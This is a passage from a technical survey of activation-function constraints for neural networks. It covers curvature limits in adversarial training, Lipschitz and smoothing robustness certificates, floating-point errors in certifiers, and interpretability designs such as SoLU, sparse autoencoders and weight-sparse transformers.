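Limiting curvature helps an attacker who uses gradients. If |σ″| is at most 7, a change of 0.03 in a unit's input changes the slope of its activation function by at most 0.21. The gradient therefore stays informative over a longer distance than in k-WTA. It is also more informative during adversarial training, which relies on PGD.

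Yu and colleagues trained a separate network for each curvature setting and attacked it with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose with the maximum second derivative, peaked when it was between 4 and 10, and then fell. The peak was in the same range for two architectures, three methods of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the same adversarial training throughout:

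| Activation function | Largest second derivative | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Adjustable function above | 7.0 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The gain is 3.4 points over ReLU and 3.1 over GELU, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. This is much smaller than the gains claimed for the random and spiking defences, but the evidence for it is better. The 54.79% is still only an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. But the advantage over ReLU would disappear only if that attack lowered this figure by 3.4 points more than it lowered ReLU's, and there is no reason to expect that from a smooth function.

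The exact size of the gain is uncertain because Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting. They also compared the best setting of the adjustable function with standard functions, which favours the adjustable one. Curvature alone doesn't explain the results, since ELU bends more sharply than GELU and does far worse.

Their explanation is also incomplete. They argue that an activation function with too little curvature limits what the network can express, while one with too much makes the training loss change sharply as the weights change. Other researchers have linked such sharp changes to poorer robustness on new images. The loss was flattest when the activation function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, but they measured this on networks without adversarial training.

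The first half of that explanation can't be literally true. Swish is the same adjustable function with α = 1, and in general

σ_α(x) = σ₁(αx) / α

A network with α = 14 therefore computes the same function as a Swish network whose weights and offsets into each unit are 14 times larger and whose weights out of it are 14 times smaller. Both activation functions allow the same set of networks, including the same fragile ones, but training produced a network with 54.79% robust accuracy with one and 48.08% with the other. The curvature limit must work by changing which weights training produces. On its own it guarantees nothing about the output, because large enough weights can undo it.

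### Hiding errors and removing them

A constraint can hide the loss surface from an attacker, or it can change which inputs the network misclassifies. Hiding the surface lowers A(x), the loss an attack finds, but not M(x), the worst possible loss.

Spiking networks allow an unusually clean test for hiding, because changing the surrogate gradient doesn't change the network's predictions or its true robust accuracy. Under FGSM, the measured accuracy of Schmolli and colleagues' converted network ranged from 88.83% to 41.1% depending only on the backward pass, so the entire difference came from the quality of the attack. An evaluator can test any constraint the same way by keeping the forward pass fixed and varying only the attack.

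A constraint can also both reduce real errors and hide others from gradient attacks, and its effect on real errors may depend on the perturbation budget. Schmolli and colleagues compared their converted spiking network with the ordinary network it came from. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the spiking network kept 36.3% accuracy at 8/255 and the ordinary one kept 32.7%, so spiking may have helped slightly. At 2/255, however, their strongest gradient attacks left the spiking network with 62.6% accuracy and the ordinary one with 79.4%. The surrogate gradients had hidden many of the spiking network's errors, and at 2/255 it probably made more errors than the ordinary network.

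## Constraints that come with a proof

Nearly every robust accuracy so far has been an upper bound. A lower bound requires a proof about how fast the network's scores can change. A constraint on the activations can form part of that proof, but only if the weights are constrained too.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Let F(x) be the list of scores a network gives to image x. F has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of images x and x′,

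‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The double bars mean ordinary Euclidean length, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose the top label leads the runner-up by a margin m, and an attacker adds a change δ to the image. The scores then change by a list of numbers v, whose length is at most L‖δ‖. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise a rival's by the same amount. With a total length of ‖v‖, each score can move by ‖v‖/√2, so the lead shrinks by √2‖v‖ at most. No change shorter than

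r = m / (√2 · L)

can therefore alter the label. With L = 1 and m = 0.5, this certified radius is about 0.354. The usual test radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141, which requires a lead of only 0.2.

Computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise in their tutorial on these methods, *Lipschitz Thinking*. This works for any new image, though the certified radius may be tiny.

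A large lead means little unless L is known. Brau and colleagues plotted the lead around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 started with a lead of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.34 under the formula.

### Why the activation function is not enough

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. So an ordinary ReLU network always has a finite L, but the product is usually too large to be a useful bound. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the bound is about a million, and a lead of 10 gives a certified radius of 0.000007.

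No activation function can fix this, because W may already have moved two nearly identical images far apart. The remedy is to limit every weight matrix to a spectral norm of at most 1 and use an activation function that never increases the distance between two inputs. This keeps the product at or below 1 for any number of layers.

Engineers can limit the weights in several ways. Adding a penalty to the training loss pulls each matrix towards the limit but doesn't guarantee that it gets there. A stricter method computes W from unrestricted parameters θ with a formula that can produce only permitted matrices, such as

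W = exp(θ − θᵀ)

This is always an orthogonal matrix, which preserves every distance. In two dimensions, it is a rotation, and training can change only the angle.

The attention layers in today's language models have no finite Lipschitz constant, because the weights they apply to an input depend partly on that input. Researchers have designed replacements, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

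### Sorting the values instead of deleting them

ReLU never increases distances, so a ReLU network with limited weights has valid certificates, but they tend to be poor. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that such a network can't even represent the absolute value |x|. They proposed GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it becomes MaxMin:

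MaxMin(u, v) = (max(u, v), min(u, v))

To compute |x|, a first layer can turn x into the pair (x, −x)/√2, which has the same length as x. MaxMin turns the pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 give exactly |x|. With ReLU instead of MaxMin, the best output weights of the same total length give |x|/2. Halving the slope also halves the lead that a certificate could use, though it doesn't make the ReLU network unsafe.

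MaxMin never increases distances either. If two pairs (u, v) and (u′, v′) are in the same order, sorting leaves the distance between them unchanged. If they are in opposite orders, with u ≥ v and u′ ≤ v′, sorting reduces the squared distance by 2(u − v)(v′ − u′), which is never negative.

k-winners-take-all has a property that is easy to mistake for this one. It only sets values to zero, so it never makes a vector longer. For a linear layer, that would be enough, since Wy − Wy′ = W(y − y′), and a limit on lengths is also a limit on distances. For k-WTA it isn't. Suppose two units have values of 1.001 and 1.000, and the second rises by 0.002:

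| Activation function | Output before | Output after | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | (1.001, 1.000) | (1.002, 1.001) | 0.0014 |
| k-WTA, k = 1 | (1.001, 0) | (0, 1.002) | 1.416 |

k-WTA has magnified the difference about 700 times, and this factor has no upper limit, so k-WTA has no finite L. Both functions discard information: MaxMin forgets which unit had the larger value, while k-WTA forgets the smaller value. At the moment of a swap, the two values are equal, so forgetting which was which causes no jump.

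*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, derives GroupSort's Lipschitz constant of 1 from the fact that sorting preserves a vector's length. The conclusion is true, but an argument from length alone doesn't establish it. k-WTA never lengthens a vector either, and neither does its gradient wherever it exists, yet k-WTA has no Lipschitz constant because, unlike GroupSort, it isn't continuous.

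The choice among suitable activation functions seems to matter much less than the limit on the weights. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced MaxMin with a function that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the units and leaves the rest unchanged. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 72.7% to 73.2%.

### Certifying an average

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates without constraining the activations or the weights. They start with any base network f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies, runs f on each, and returns the most common label. If f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B, then no change shorter than

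R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter g's label. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

With two labels, the proof is short. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all networks that label a share p_A of the original cloud correctly, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that network, the correct share falls to

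Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and f is right on 90% of the copies, the radius is 0.64.

This certificate applies to g, not f. In the example, f is wrong on a tenth of the noisy copies. Some of its errors may lie extremely close to the original image, and it may even mislabel the original. An engineer who certifies g and then deploys f to save computing time has no guarantee.

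The theorem assumes nothing about the base network f, so f could be a k-WTA network. Averaging over noise, which attackers used to get around k-WTA's jumps, would then be part of the classifier. The tolerance of random noise that Xiao and colleagues measured would also help by raising p_A, which increases the radius. But Cohen and colleagues train their base networks on noisy images, and that training may give a ReLU network the same tolerance.

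Nobody can compute g exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on a 2019 graphics card. They allowed up to a 0.1% chance that each stated radius was wrong. Ordinary predictions can use far fewer copies (100 took 0.15 seconds), but the classifier abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change g's label but may be able to force frequent abstentions.

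Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, we can conclude only that p_A ≥ 0.99993 at that level of confidence, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25 certifies 69.0% of handwritten digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.00. The drop to zero comes from the certification method, and true robustness may decline much more gradually.

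### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The best deterministic results below come from LipNeXt, a network of up to two billion weights built entirely from layers with a constant of 1. BRONet, its strongest rival from 2025, uses another formula for orthogonal weights. On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than deterministic methods do. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before passing it to a standard classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still uses that method as its ImageNet baseline.

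| Test set | ℓ2 radius | Method | Unaltered images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion model (2022) | not reported here | 71% |
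| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing (2019) | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | LipNeXt (2026) | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, the best deterministic network of 2026 certifies fewer images than smoothing did in 2019. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute. That is a fair reason to want deterministic certificates, but nearly 15 points is a lot to give up to remove so small a risk. Scaling alone is closing the gap slowly. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights added 1.3 points.

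The best empirical result on CIFAR-10 is the 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison, and Brau and colleagues cite a similar record of 74%. These figures can't be used to judge whether LipNeXt, at 81.7%, is more robust, because each test allows changes that the other forbids. The empirical tests allow every pixel value to change by up to 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about twelve times the certified radius of 36/255. But the ℓ2 test allows a single value to change by 36/255, which the per-pixel test forbids.

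Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket the true robust accuracy when both are measured in the same norm, as *LiST* (2026) notes. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tests a small CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. The certificate covers 46.1% of the network's predictions, whether or not they are correct, and attacks change at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are unresolved, and much of that uncertainty probably comes from a loose Lipschitz bound.

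### Small radii and wrong answers

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is small. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one step of 1/255 produces a change of length 55.4/255, which a certificate with that radius doesn't cover. Cohen and colleagues calculate that even a radius of 1.0 only allows an attacker to change ten pixels by 80 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

Engineers can choose another norm. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) uses the fact that MaxMin also never increases the largest single difference between two lists. With suitable limits on the weights, this gives a per-pixel radius of m/(2L), where L now bounds the largest change in any score relative to the largest change in any pixel value. The proof is no harder, but a network trained for one norm may have very small certificates in the other.

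A certificate also establishes only that a prediction is stable. A network that labels every image "cat" has L = 0 and is robust at every radius. In Murray's tests, a network that classified particle-physics data had certificates for 82.9% of its predictions, although only 71.9% of its predictions were correct. About a quarter of the certified predictions were wrong. Certified accuracy excludes these, but a user can't exclude them for new inputs whose correct labels are unknown.

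### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proofs assume a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds nearly every result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. If the same terms are reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the answer is 1.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a verifier that ignored floating-point error. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact radius. To fix this, it proposes rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds them outwards, so that the exact value stays between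 them.

The program that issues the certificates can also be wrong. A common way to calculate a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found serious flaws of this general kind in the reference program for GloRo, a published method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that radius were widespread. Gram iteration avoids underestimating the spectral norm by approaching it from above.

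Rounding makes a network's output change in tiny jumps. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still fall on opposite sides of a jump, so a rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant. Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, however, so their slack might be expected to absorb the rounding errors. Murray tested this on a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified and that itself used exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates for normally trained 32-bit networks, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search among ordinary digital images found none at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

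The results changed when Murray assumed that an attacker had supplied the weights. He altered three networks to greatly magnify their rounding errors, which lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The certifier, whose proofs assume exact arithmetic, still certified 9,549 of 10,000 handwritten digits for one of them, and 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

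Murray's repair adds a term to the certificate. Let K be the most that the lead can change per unit of change in the image, and ε the radius to certify. The new condition is

m − Kε − E > 0

where E is a proved limit on how much rounding can distort the lead at the original image and anywhere within the radius. With this term, the certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It also rejected some valid ones, though measurements from a more precise run of the network recovered part of the loss. These are the shares of test images that each version certified and the network classified correctly:

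| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With precise measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing images | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The repaired certifier takes milliseconds per image, but in 16-bit arithmetic it certifies nothing for any of the networks. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. Its 81.7% is therefore a result about an idealised network. Nobody has proved that the figure for the real network is close to this, but it may be very close, since the false certificates Murray found for normally trained networks in 16-bit arithmetic had radii below 0.01.

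Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, object more broadly that the verifiers they tested check the mathematical network and not the program that will run. They built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's arithmetic and behave differently on different machines. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. More precise verification doesn't help if the deployed program still rounds.

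Murray's limit on rounding errors answers part of this objection, because it holds for any order of addition. But it assumes a known number format and standard rounding, and his certifier handles only fairly small, fully connected ReLU networks. He had a computer check the theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

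## Activation functions meant to make neurons readable

A certificate can show that a label won't change, but not why the network assigned it. To find out, researchers examine the network's activations, and some have designed activation functions to make those activations easier to read. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic tested one such function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). More neurons looked readable, but the fix that made the models competitive also allowed hidden features to return.

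### Why neurons are hard to read

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information between tokens. They alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which consist of two weight matrices with an activation function between them. Researchers call the units of an MLP layer neurons.

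A person could read a layer neuron by neuron if each neuron responded to only one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A common explanation for why neurons are hard to read is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as "this text is in German". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced superposition in tiny networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, a network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When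 each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a strength of 1 also produces a reading of cos 72°, or 0.31, along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero leaves only the true feature, at 0.69. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, the absent feature gets a false reading of 0.31, so the scheme works well only if features rarely occur together. Larger layers can fit far more features this way, because n neurons allow only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

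Researchers can try to prevent superposition, or they can train an ordinary network and look for the directions afterwards. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of item i, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this input, and b is a fixed offset. A single ReLU layer computes the strengths:

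f(x) = max(0, W(x − b) + c)

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of up to 131,072 items. By mid-2024, researchers were applying the method to models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Some newer autoencoders use the k-winners-take-all rule, keeping only the k largest strengths.

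### SoLU and the repair that undid part of it

SoLU was an attempt at prevention. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with

SoLU(x)ⱼ = xⱼ · e^(xⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ)

The factor multiplying xⱼ is the softmax, the formula that also turns a network's scores into probabilities. These examples show its effect:

(4, 1, 4, 1) → about (2, 0, 2, 0)

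(4, 0, 0, 0) → about (4, 0, 0, 0)

(1, 1, 1, 1) → (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

In SoLU, large values suppress small ones, so a signal concentrated in one neuron survives while a signal spread over many neurons shrinks. Superposition relies on spread-out signals, so training with SoLU should tend to give each feature its own neuron. Training still determines what each neuron stands for, whereas in a concept bottleneck people choose the meanings in advance. SoLU's structural guarantee is looser than "at most k non-zero". The sum of the layer's activations can't exceed its largest raw value, because the softmax factors add up to one and so make that sum a weighted average of the raw values.

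With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much more readable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm step after SoLU. With this change, SoLU models ranging from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation:

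LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / std(x)

(It also applies a learned scale and offset, which don't affect the argument.) Multiplying every value by a positive number α multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by α, so LN(αx) = LN(x). The softmax divides every neuron in the layer by the same positive number, S = Σᵢ e^(xᵢ). Therefore

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · e^x / S) = LN(x · e^x)

and S drops out. But S is what shrank the spread-out signal (1, 1, 1, 1) in the first place. A layer of four neurons shows the consequence:

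| Raw values | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0.03, 0.03, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

After SoLU, the signal spread over two neurons looks negligible beside the concentrated one, but LayerNorm restores it to full size, even when its raw values are only 0.1. The spread-out signal stays suppressed only in the bottom row, where another neuron is strongly active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models had two tiers of features like this, in which features with their own neuron dominate whenever they are present, and spread-out features take effect when no such feature is present.

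The researchers read the activations before LayerNorm, while the rest of the network receives them afterwards. Dividing by S, the softmax denominator, therefore changes the activations they read but not what the model computes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train a network with x · e^x and switch to SoLU when training ends. Part of the constraint survives, because the exponential still amplifies large values relative to small ones on the same input.

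### What the blinded study measured

To test readability, Elhage and colleagues drew 60 neurons at random from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one, at each of five model sizes. For each neuron, evaluators from their own team saw about 20 passages that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

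SoLU raised the share of readable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models of 1 to 40 layers. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the benefit shrank. The largest model's neurons may have represented subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise, or SoLU may work less well in deep networks.

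They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its score was about halfway between the other two, so SoLU may account for only part of the difference.

The passages that activate a neuron strongly don't show what its weak activations mean. One member of the team examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples at different activation levels. After LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with left or right. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result matched what the algebra predicts if spread-out features are passing through. *Toy Models of Superposition* found a similar pattern in networks whose features were known. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so their strongest activations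 seemed to represent a single feature, while their weaker ones were mixed.

Anthropic's researchers later added a warning to the SoLU paper, saying they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by the examples that activate them most. They thought this method was probably a poor guide for choosing architectures, especially once someone optimises for clean top activations.

This test may favour SoLU for another reason. Dividing by S lowers a neuron's activation whenever other neurons are also strongly active, so the top examples will tend to be passages where the neuron is active almost alone, which is when it is most likely to look interpretable. One could check this directly by scoring the same trained network twice, with and without the division, since its behaviour is identical either way. The study did not make this comparison for any of its 660 neurons.

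Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU a gain. They had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of ordinary models, but with SoLU they quickly understood many of its neurons. Three of the early neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron that responded to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. They checked this interpretation against the neuron's output weights, which raised the probability of random-looking mixed-case strings and lowered that of common English words. Output weights are better evidence than a list of top examples because they show the neuron's effect on the model's predictions.

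Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to understand some features, but not to be sure that no features have been missed. Elhage and colleagues warned that the hidden features might be harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that someone who looked only at SoLU activations could get "a false sense that one understands all the features".

### Training as an adversary

Training can defeat the purpose of a constraint without violating it, much as an attacker does by finding an input that satisfies the constraint and still causes an error. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the loss usually doesn't include readability. If mixing features lowers the loss, and training can reach a way of mixing them that the constraint allows, the finished network will probably mix them.

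Bricken and colleagues show why mixing can lower the loss even under the strictest possible rule. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off. The input always contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts correctly on A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average cross-entropy loss is

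¾ · log 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is

log 2 ≈ 0.69

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which is k-winners-take-all with k = 1. This eliminated superposition, since no two neurons could combine to represent anything, but individual neurons were still polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated features. They concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce fully monosemantic language models.

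Their conclusion depends on the loss function. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, both versions of the one-neuron network have a loss of exactly 0.5, so training does not favor the mixed one. Bricken and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they use squared error. Designers can also change the loss to favor readable neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a penalty on the size of the activations removed superposition but raised the loss on the original task.

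Superposition is useful partly because it saves neurons, and in an ordinary network every neuron uses computation on every token. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that this advantage might disappear if inactive neurons required no computation. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built a layer that comes close to this by selecting exactly eight neurons from a large pool in each of several parallel channels. At four levels of compute, models with this layer predicted text better than models with ordinary MLP layers, so an exact limit on the number of active neurons doesn't have to hurt performance. The evidence for readability is weaker, because it comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories and Schug interprets combinations of neurons rather than single ones. The combination active on "dog" resembled those for other animals, but the nearest matches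 for "wore" had no obvious connection with it.

The original SoLU models performed worse because of the constraint until the researchers added LayerNorm. They expected it to help with the scale of the activations, but it also gave training a way around the constraint. People who keep whichever design performs best can therefore introduce a workaround without intending to.

Unlike an attacker, who wants the defence to fail, training does not target readability, and it will leave a neuron readable if doing so doesn't raise the loss. We should therefore expect readability constraints to fail partially, and SoLU's results fit this expectation better than the near-total collapse of k-winners-take-all does.

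### Readable descriptions of random networks

A readability test should at least give a low score to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They then trained autoencoders on both versions. Most of these autoencoders kept only the 32 largest activations.

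To score an autoencoder, Heap and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each of 100 dictionary items from text that activated it. The language model then used the description to distinguish tokens that activated the item from tokens that didn't. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When they replaced each token with fresh random noise, the scores fell close to chance, so the test does not give every autoencoder a similar score.

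The scores may have been measuring the text. Most words are rare, and a random network can preserve that pattern, so an autoencoder can find an item that responds to one particular word. Heap and colleagues found that items from random networks were usually tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while items from trained networks became less token-specific in later layers, so this measurement did distinguish the two. The scores also differed more between trained and random networks in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

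The result shows that a high average score can't establish that features found in trained models reflect anything the models learned, but it doesn't show that those features are spurious. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with random networks.

Transcoders, which are related to autoencoders and use sparse features to imitate a network's layers, can also misdescribe the network's real computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy network with known workings. The transcoders could rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers.

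*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that researchers use several criteria for a readable unit, which don't always agree. For example, a unit might respond to a coherent set of inputs, have a short description, or play a single causal role. The SoLU evaluators used the first criterion, for strong activations only, and Heap and colleagues based their scores on the second. Neither evaluation provides much evidence about causal roles.

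### Limiting the weights instead

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested causal roles directly, using a rule that mainly limits weights. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set a milder limit on activations, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

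A zero weight guarantees more than a zero activation. If the weight from one neuron to another is zero, the first can't directly influence the second on any input. Gao calls this the big advantage of weight sparsity in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. It rules out interference weights, which connect unrelated features only because those features overlap.

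Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of internal units, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same general performance. Removing only the circuit's units badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

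The string-closing circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One early neuron detects quotation marks and another records which kind they are. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates the list's nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would cause errors, and that a very long list would dilute the average and hide the nesting. Both attacks worked, and long lists caused errors in ordinary models too. Predicting unfamiliar errors is much stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting examples already seen. However, the researchers studied only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they looked simple.

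The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Some concepts were still spread over several units, and some units carried information in how strongly they activated as well as in whether they activated.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple English stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but the search could also find circuits for things the model didn't do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

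LayerNorm was again part of the problem. Removing most of a network's units shrinks its activations, and the final LayerNorm magnifies what remains, so a few units can have an effect that originally took many. When Drori held LayerNorm's scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. Some units also meant something different in the circuit than in the full model.

As Drori says, these results count against the method of finding circuits, not against sparse weights. They don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. This limitation doesn't apply to the bracket attacks, because diluting the list caused errors in the complete model.

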